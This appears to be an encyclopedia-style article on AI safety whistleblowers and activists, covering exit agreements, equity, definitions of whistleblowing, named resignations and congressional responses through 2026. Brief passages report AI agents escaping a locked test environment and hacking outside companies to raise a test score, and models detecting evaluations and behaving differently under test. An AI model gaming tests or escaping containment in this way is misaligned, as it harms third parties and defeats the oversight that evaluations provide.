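# Whistleblowers and activists in the AI safety movement: who speaks out against frontier AI companies, and what it costs them

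## The companies, the movement and the people who oppose them

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and company employees who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023, a growing number of people in and around it have come into open conflict with the companies that build the technology. Some are whistleblowers, meaning current or former members of an organisation who disclose wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. Others are employees who left and publicly gave their company's conduct as the reason. Still others are outside campaigners, many of them software developers who gave up their jobs for the cause.

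AI safety whistleblowers and activists speak out against a small number of frontier AI companies, or frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. Meta, xAI and younger firms such as Thinking Machines compete with them.

### Why many insiders fear the technology

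The gravest worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Researchers have no reliable way to make such a system pursue what its builders intend, a problem they call alignment. Many of them think a superintelligence with the wrong aims could escape human control and kill everyone.

Some of the people who say this hold senior posts in the companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported two examples from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was writing in a personal capacity, gave his impression that among AI developers "the more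 senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The article also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in general, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training, and Altman said that the pace of development might have to give society time to adapt.

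Most of the disputes stem from the question of why people with these fears keep building the technology. Marks cited commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. At Anthropic the second reason amounts to a strategy, on the reasoning that rivals will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a company alert to the danger to get there first. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, because stronger models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they do not. Anthropic's strategy depends on two guesses that nobody can check in advance: that rivals would be more careless, and that a company in the lead would use its lead to slow down while investors and competitors press it to do the opposite.

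### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the chief executives of three leading companies, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

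The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. The statement explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Brevity also made it easy for chief executives to sign. The sentence calls for no pause or regulation and names no company, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it and continue training models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, also signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

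The signatures changed what employees had to argue. After May 2023, an OpenAI employee who warned that the technology might end in extinction was repeating a statement the head of the company had signed. The remaining dispute was over whether a company whose leaders believed this was testing, spending and releasing products accordingly.

A second collective text, "Pacing the Frontier", was published three years later, on 28 July 2026, and went somewhat further. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies that build frontier models. SiliconANGLE listed Amodei among them in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary.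 A person could support that request without wanting a slowdown yet.

### Critics and employees in one community

In AI, unlike in most industries, safety campaigners and engineers are often colleagues, or were until recently. Hubinger and Marks work for the company whose lack of a plan they describe. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists OpenAI among the research groups that the AI community set up to understand and shape the technology's effects on society, along with the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies. Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner article *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. People who professed a concern for safety founded both companies, and others with the same concern now oppose them.

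Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, called the wider group an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how their field works and a common policy project. He counted academics, graduate students, campaigners and company researchers as members. Critics and employees often have friends and funders in common, and they argue on the same forums, above all LessWrong, which carried much of the early writing on AI risk. These ties make it easy for a worried employee to find a sympathetic listener outside the company, but they can also make criticism personal, because critics and the people they criticize may be former teammates or housemates.

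### Salary, equity and vesting

Belfield attributed much of the AI community's influence to the scarcity of skilled people, whom companies competed to hire and could not easily do without. The same scarcity raises their pay, which now ties many of them closely to the companies' success.

Unlike salary, which comes in cash, equity is a stake in the company. It may take the form of shares, a promise of shares, or stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a price set when the company grants the options. If the company grows and its shares rise in value, the holder can still buy them at the old price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports figures from the filing Anthropic made before it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of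 other equity. The company sold its shares to the public at $83, so an employee with 10,000 options at the average price could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000.

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put Anthropic staff's combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early hires pull that average up. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, so the median holding was probably much closer to $10 million than to $44 million. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Fortune (2026) reports that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000.

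Employees earn their equity gradually by staying at the company, a process called "vesting". At start-ups, equity usually vests over four years with a one-year "cliff", an initial period when nothing vests (Walker, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Under this pattern, an employee granted 4,800 shares that vest monthly after the cliff would get none if they left after eleven months. After twelve months they would have 1,200, and each further month would add 100, so someone who resigned after two years would keep 2,400 and forfeit the other half. OpenAI had a six-month cliff, which it removed in December 2025, as Nusca (2025) reported in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The stated aim was to let new staff take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first equity vested.

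Vested equity can still be hard to turn into money. A private company's shares have no open market, so employees usually wait for the company to arrange a sale to chosen investors. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees qualified for the sale OpenAI was preparing in August 2025 if they had worked there for at least two years. They went on to sell about $6.6 billion of stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025). A stock market listing relaxes the company's control over sales only gradually. Anthropic's staff, except the founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after the company reported its 2026 earnings. An employee with valuable shares may therefore depend for years on the employer's rules about who may sell and when.

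### Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Technology companies ask nearly all new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's private information. Most critics accept the need for these agreements, since an employee could otherwise take model designs or security details to a competitor, but the agreements become a problem when the private information is evidence of danger.

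A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public information. Companies tend to present it when an employee leaves, often in return for money. Suppose a former employee wants to say that a company skipped a test before releasing a model. If only insiders know about the test, a confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing it. If the company has already admitted skipping the test, the former employee may repeat that fact under a confidentiality agreement, but calling the omission reckless could breach a non-disparagement agreement. Some non-disparagement agreements also forbid signers to mention that the agreement exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who says nothing has no complaints or is bound by a contract. In May 2024, it became public that OpenAI had used non-disparagement agreements and that people who refused to sign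 risked losing vested equity.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two responses open to a member who is unhappy with an organisation. The member can leave, which he called exit, or use voice, which Belfield quotes him as describing as an attempt to "change, rather than escape from" a bad state of affairs. Loyalty is the attachment that leads people to put off exit and try voice first. Voice usually has more influence when the speaker could credibly leave.

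| Form of opposition | Who does it | Who hears it | What it draws on | In Hirschman's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a concern internally | A current employee | Managers, the board, a safety team | Private information that stays in the company | Voice |
| Disclosing to outsiders | A current or former employee | A regulator, a legislator, a journalist | Private information, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Voice that goes over the company's head |
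| Resigning in public | A departing employee | The public and former colleagues | Opinion and public facts, sometimes new facts | Exit together with voice |
| Protesting from outside | Anyone | The public, governments, company staff | Public information | Voice without membership |

People combine these options or move from one to the next, and a resignation often follows an unanswered internal complaint. Pay and contracts affect each choice. Unvested equity makes leaving more expensive, and a non-disparagement agreement bars departing employees who sign it from criticizing the company.

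Hirschman also noticed that a customer who stops buying a bad product is rid of it, but a member who quits an organisation that harms everyone still lives with the harm. An AI researcher who expects a catastrophe is in the same position as that member. Resigning gives the researcher no protection and may leave the company with one fewer careful person, which is a serious argument for staying. It is also an argument for resigning publicly if objecting internally has failed.

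Hassabis himself once said that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet", a remark Belfield uses to open his paper. The evidence that pressure from staff works comes largely from 2018, when Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract after employees protested, and a one-day strike by 20,000 workers over sexual harassment helped to end forced arbitration for its full-time staff. Google could make those concessions and remain the same business, but a frontier lab that stopped training frontier models would be giving up its main product.

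Outside protesters fit the scheme least well because they have no job at the company to leave. The best-known group is PauseAI, an international organisation that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries in May 2024, ahead of a government summit on AI in Seoul.

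### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- April 2018: About 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, by Belfield's count.
- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google over his fears about AI, a departure that TechSpot mentions in its report on the extinction statement.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma puts his job on hold and founds PauseAI in Utrecht.
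- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk.
- May 2024: Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and criticises its safety culture, and the company's non-disparagement agreements become public.
- June 2025: PauseAI holds its largest protest up to that time, outside Google DeepMind's London office.
- Early 2026: Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, as Engadget reports in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.
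- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 7 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning, and two serving colleagues endorse parts of it, as Nolan reports.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq while protesters gather outside the exchange's New York site.

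## Whistleblowing and resigning in public

Journalists tend to call anyone who leaves an AI company with a warning a whistleblower. Scholars reserve the word for people who reveal wrongdoing, and several of the best-known people to leave frontier labs either don't meet this definition or only arguably do. Regulators and reporters can check a disclosure, but when a warning contains no new facts, the public has to rely on the judgement of the person giving it.

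### Near and Miceli's definition

The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. Under their definition, whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act. For example, a drug company employee who finds that managers deleted reports of side effects, and who sends copies to the medicines regulator, is a whistleblower.

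A whistleblower has to be an insider. Near and Miceli included former members, so an employee who resigns before speaking out still qualifies. A journalist who uncovers the deleted reports does not, and neither does a protester outside the building. Insiders have access to information that outsiders lack, and their employer can punish them for disclosing it.

To count as a whistleblower, the insider also has to disclose something. Near and Miceli accepted reports made within the organisation, for example to its board. The accounting scholar Peter Jubb proposed a narrower definition in 1999, which covers only disclosures to outsiders by someone with privileged access to information. Under either definition, an employee who gives an opinion about facts that everyone already knows has disclosed very little.

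Near and Miceli define wrongdoing broadly, to include illegal, immoral and illegitimate practices. Illegal practices are the easiest to identify. Whether a practice is immoral depends on whose morality applies, and a legal practice can still be illegitimate if it exceeds the organisation's proper authority. The practice must also be under the employer's control, which excludes complaints about harm the company could not have prevented.

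Lastly, the recipient must be able to do something with the information. A regulator, court or board can act on it directly, while a newspaper can report it to people who have the power to make a company change.

### Where AI risk strains the definition

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab comes to believe that the company's next model may escape human control. Training it breaks no federal statute, because Congress has not banned building models that their makers may be unable to control. The plan isn't secret either, since the company describes it to investors, and its chief executive may have signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The researcher can still call the work immoral, which is enough under Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing. But equally informed colleagues may sincerely disagree, and an official who agrees with the researcher has no rule to enforce.

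The harm the AI researcher warns of also lies in the future. The drug company has already deleted the reports, and patients may already have fallen ill. Jubb's definition covers wrongdoing that is "actual, suspected or anticipated", so a prediction can count, but nobody can confirm it by checking records. Several years without a catastrophe would be consistent with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and also with an estimate a hundred times lower.

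Another difficulty is that a lab that stops training its own models cannot make its rivals stop, and its managers can use the familiar argument that less careful competitors would carry on. An employee who objects to the race is therefore objecting to the whole industry and, in part, to the governments that have not restrained it.

Ordinary whistleblowing remains possible at an AI company. An employee might learn that managers skipped a safety test they had promised to run, or hid a security breach from customers. A regulator could check either claim now, even if the employee cares about it mainly because of what a more powerful model might do later.

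### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Burga (2024) reported on it for TIME in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, one of whom still worked there. Seven gave their names, including the former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The other six signed anonymously, four of them while still working at OpenAI. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI, endorsed the letter.

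The signatories argued in steps:

1. Advanced AI carries serious risks, which range from deeper inequality to loss of control and human extinction. The companies themselves acknowledge them.
2. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and their own special governance arrangements are not enough to change that.
3. They hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
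4. They have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public, and not all of them will do so voluntarily.
5. As long as governments do not oversee them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
6. Broad confidentiality agreements prevent those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault.
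7. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not fill the gap, because it concentrates on illegal activity and many of the feared risks are not yet regulated.

After the 2023 statement, few people in the industry could reject the opening claim about risk, and the claim about private information is also hard to dispute. The argument depends more on the inference that employees should be free to go public because they are among the few who could hold a company to account. Accepting that inference requires some confidence that an individual employee can tell a real danger from a disagreement with a manager and judge which details are safe to reveal.

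The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise these concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
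- Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company has good reason to be wary of the last of these. One employee would in effect decide when the other processes had failed, and describing a weak safeguard could help an attacker as well as inform the public. The signatories partly addressed these concerns by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and by saying that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to a hotline that employees could already use to raise concerns anonymously.

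The technology newsletter Platformer objected that the letter offered few specifics. The letter described companies that might be concealing dangers but didn't name a danger that any company had concealed. The signatories answered that confidentiality kept them from saying more. This was plausible, as OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements had become public only weeks before, but readers still could not tell which signatories knew of something alarming. The demands concern the procedure for raising concerns, so they make sense even if every lab is behaving well, but an example would have shown that the lack of a procedure had already done harm.

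The letter was hardly whistleblowing by Near and Miceli's standard. It was a request for conditions under which the people who wrote it, or their colleagues, could blow the whistle later. Kokotajlo has since described his own departure in similar terms, telling a Senate subcommittee that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and partly to "speak more freely" (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

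### Leike, Balaji, Sharma and Hitzig

Jan Leike had left OpenAI a few weeks before the letter. He had co-led its "superalignment" team, which the company created to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. In posts in May 2024, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

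The remark about computing power was inside information relevant to a public promise. OpenAI had announced in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to this work. However, Leike gave no figures and accused nobody of breaking a rule. His posts are best described as a public resignation that included one checkable fact. They carried weight mainly because he was responsible for this work and was saying that the company did not give it enough priority.

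Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped collect and organise the internet data on which it trained its models. In October 2024 he told The New York Times that the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. He also published an essay on his website that went through the tests American courts use to decide what counts as fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. One of those tests concerns damage to the market for the original work. Balaji argued that chatbots competed with the sites whose text they had learned from, and pointed to the fall in visits to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI maintained that fair use protected its training on publicly available data.

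Balaji, who died the following month, fits Near and Miceli's definition better than Leike does. He was a former insider who accused his employer of breaking the law, and courts could rule on the accusation. The newspaper he spoke to was suing OpenAI over copyright, and its lawyers soon named him in a filing as someone likely to hold relevant documents. But much of his contribution was legal argument. Outsiders already knew in general terms that OpenAI had trained on copyrighted text, and the open question was whether the law allowed it. His concern was also easier to state as a charge of present wrongdoing because it was unrelated to extinction.

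Two further researchers left in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted his resignation letter on 9 February. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not specify why he was leaving. The letter had footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer ranked it among the wackiest resignation letters its readers would ever see. Some of the mockery was about style, but the letter's vagueness was a real weakness. The line about values could be an accusation against Anthropic or a reflection on working life in general, and it would give an official nothing to investigate.

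Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her departure two days later in The New York Times, where she wrote about advertising in chatbots. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, she wrote, and BBC News reported her warning that advertisements drawing on those confidences could manipulate people in ways that nobody can yet understand or prevent. She thought OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using the product. Unlike Sharma, Hitzig identified a practice, said who controlled it and explained how it could do harm. But her main complaint was about a commercial strategy that OpenAI pursued openly, and a reader could assess her argument without relying on anything she had seen at work.

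### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate of Cambridge, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent about three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, from earlier in 2026, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it acquires its general abilities by learning to predict text and other data. Booth (2026), who interviewed Coxon for TIME in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that many of the best-known people to leave with a warning had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped to build the abilities he now feared. Asked whether he regretted that work, he said "definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

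Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and denied that this was a marketing stunt. According to the extract in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he thought that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he had heard the same people express fear in private.

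Coxon told Booth that he left because he had concluded that AI progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single discovery. He cited mathematics as evidence of the speed. OpenAI had recently announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and had used roughly 10,000 AI agents working at once for 88 hours. Coxon feared that if AI became as good at AI research, each generation of models would help to build the next one faster. His evidence for the lack of control was that summer's escape of OpenAI's agents, whose targets had included the AI company Hugging Face. He described loss of control as "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted.

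He was measured in his criticism of Anthropic itself. Common Dreams, citing his interview with The Wall Street Journal, reported that he had moved there from OpenAI because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts earnest. He objected to taking part in an industry-wide rush towards systems that improve themselves. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify pressing on.

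Coxon told Axios that models now detect when researchers are testing them and reason about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well only when it detects a test can pass safety evaluations and still be dangerous in use. AI companies had already reported in their own publications that models detect tests, so Coxon was confirming a known problem.

At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to accelerate "recursive self-improvement", which means using powerful internal models to develop their successors faster. No employer could have met that request alone, because it required rivals to agree.

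### Whether "whistleblower" fits Coxon

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, and so did the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026). He easily meets some of Near and Miceli's conditions. He was an insider until the day he posted, and his audience included legislators who could regulate his former employer. He also accused both companies of irresponsible conduct, which could generously be counted as an allegation of immorality.

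Coxon disclosed no skipped test, hidden incident or broken rule at Anthropic, and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. The closest his post came to a revelation was its claim that senior people were more afraid in private than in public. That is inside information, and it could matter to an investor or a senator who had believed a reassuring interview. Three Anthropic safety researchers, including Hubinger, openly backed him, so the public did not have to rely on his word alone about how people there felt.

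But when critics called Coxon a "doomer", he answered that people need only look at the chief executives' public statements. This reply works well against the charge of extremism. It also weakens the case for calling him a whistleblower, because it depends on the companies' leaders having already expressed much the same fear.

"Public resignation" describes what Coxon did more accurately than "whistleblowing". It also credits his restraint in not alleging a cover-up, when hinting at one could have attracted at least as much attention. Someone who prefers "whistleblowing" could argue that the wrongdoing is the race itself, and that dangerous conduct does not become acceptable because a company does it openly. Near and Miceli's wording allows this reading, because it does not require the practice to be secret. But if openly pursued plans count, any employee who resigns over a published strategy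 is a whistleblower, and the word no longer distinguishes people who disclose evidence from those who offer a judgement.

### How people received the warning

The post drew far more views than any earlier departure had. It had more than 90 million in its first 24 hours and over 150 million by 10 September, when Forlini (2026) criticised it in Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with 6.1 million for Leike's similar post and about a million in two days for Sharma's. A view is counted when a post appears on a screen, so certainly fewer people read and considered the argument.

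Politicians responded within days. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban "out-of-control" model development. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House of Representatives, called for a special session of Congress on AI.

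Other readers were unimpressed. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, dismissed the post as "sanctimonious doomer posting". Forlini complained that it was vague, left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do, and gave no proof or examples that a regulator could use. Platformer had made much the same objection to the 2024 letter, whose signatories said they were not allowed to be specific. Coxon instead said that he was concerned about the direction of the industry, not a hidden incident. He did propose a remedy in interviews, but it was thin.

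The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is older than this episode. Sceptics argue that talk of doom makes AI products seem all-powerful, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, could profit from that impression. The theory is a weak explanation of Coxon's own motives. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest in the industry, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. It is harder to settle whether the episode made Anthropic look more powerful to investors, whatever he intended.

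Some commentators paid less attention to Coxon than to the colleagues who agreed with him. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, observed that former employees had made such claims before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he found it more shocking that current employees endorsed this one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also judged that support from Hubinger, who had not resigned, made the warning "vastly more explosive".

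Lichtenberg offered two further explanations for the size of the audience. The first is that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left, and by September at least 71 percent of respondents in two polls opposed having one built nearby. Coxon, unlike Leike in 2024, was therefore addressing people who already resented the industry. The second is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

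### What followed in Congress

In the days after the post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). The Republican leaders of both chambers showed little urgency, and the House had only a few working days left before the November elections. A senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still favoured a special committee on AI, partly to spare existing staff the work of learning about it.

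The claim that Coxon changed legislation rests mainly on one Senate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating it with two Republicans, Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune. LaCasse (2026), summarising that report for an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill.

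The senators may have begun work before the resignation, since they are unlikely to have nearly finished a bill in two days. At one point the three were close to proposing a bill but held back because of disagreements with Anthropic, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relayed the Washington newsletter Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against companies. Coxon's post may have given the senators a reason to hurry, but by 29 September the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties still had not agreed on the text.

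The other main proposals had mixed origins.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' bill | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Address the risks of advanced AI | Under negotiation by 10 September 2026, stalled by late September |
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Before Coxon resigned |
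| House "kill switch" bill | Lieu, Moran | Require a means for a person to shut an AI system down | Before Coxon resigned |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, Obernolte | Regulate frontier AI comprehensively | Before Coxon resigned, revised by December |
| Senate "kill switch" bill | Kennedy | Require a shutdown mechanism | Announced the week after |
| Pause and ban | Sanders, Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced within days |
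| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones | Early December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require government approval before release | Early December 2026 |

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credited the insiders' warnings with reviving the older proposals. The proposals' sponsors often gave another reason. When Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, they wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. Kokotajlo included the attack on Hugging Face in his testimony to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. Those break-ins happened before Coxon resigned and had helped to persuade him too.

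Donald Trump, by contrast, dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX" on 14 September, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three bills that week, none of which had a date for a vote. By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections dealt with the cost of electricity for AI.

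Coxon received a more direct invitation from New York City. Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of local safety bills, and Coxon was due to do so on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Federal proposals had become much stronger by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills: the SAFE AI draft, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. None had become law, and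 Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described members looking ahead to the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

There is good evidence that Coxon influenced Congress in the second week of September, when members cited him by name and people close to the Senate talks credited him with motivating a bill. The evidence weakens with each month after that, because AI was a major issue in the elections that followed and more warnings came from inside the companies. Even in September, he was not the only insider speaking out. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written two days before the resignation that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. The December bills might have looked much the same if Coxon had not resigned,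 although fewer members of Congress would probably have been talking about extinction in September.

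## Exit agreements and the money given up

Coxon criticised two former employers on the day he resigned. Until May 2024, someone who criticised OpenAI on leaving could have lost equity they had already earned. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise, and warned them that refusing put their vested equity at risk.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

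OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which gave them a claim on future profits in place of ordinary shares. In *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the exit terms, told McKenzie that employees thought of these units as ordinary equity and assumed that vested units were theirs. McKenzie, who used to work for the payments company Stripe, compared vested equity to salary already in the employee's bank account.

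The exit letter and "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) gave to leavers set out the process:

1. The employee resigned and OpenAI confirmed it in a letter. Units stopped vesting on the last day of work.
2. In the same letter, OpenAI told anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". A release of claims is a promise not to sue.
3. In the release itself, the employee gave up almost every legal claim against the company, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing claims under federal or state law.
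4. The employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The only people they could tell were their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and if one of those people talked, the employee was liable.
5. The employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date.
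6. If OpenAI could establish a breach, it was entitled to take the units back and recover its legal costs.

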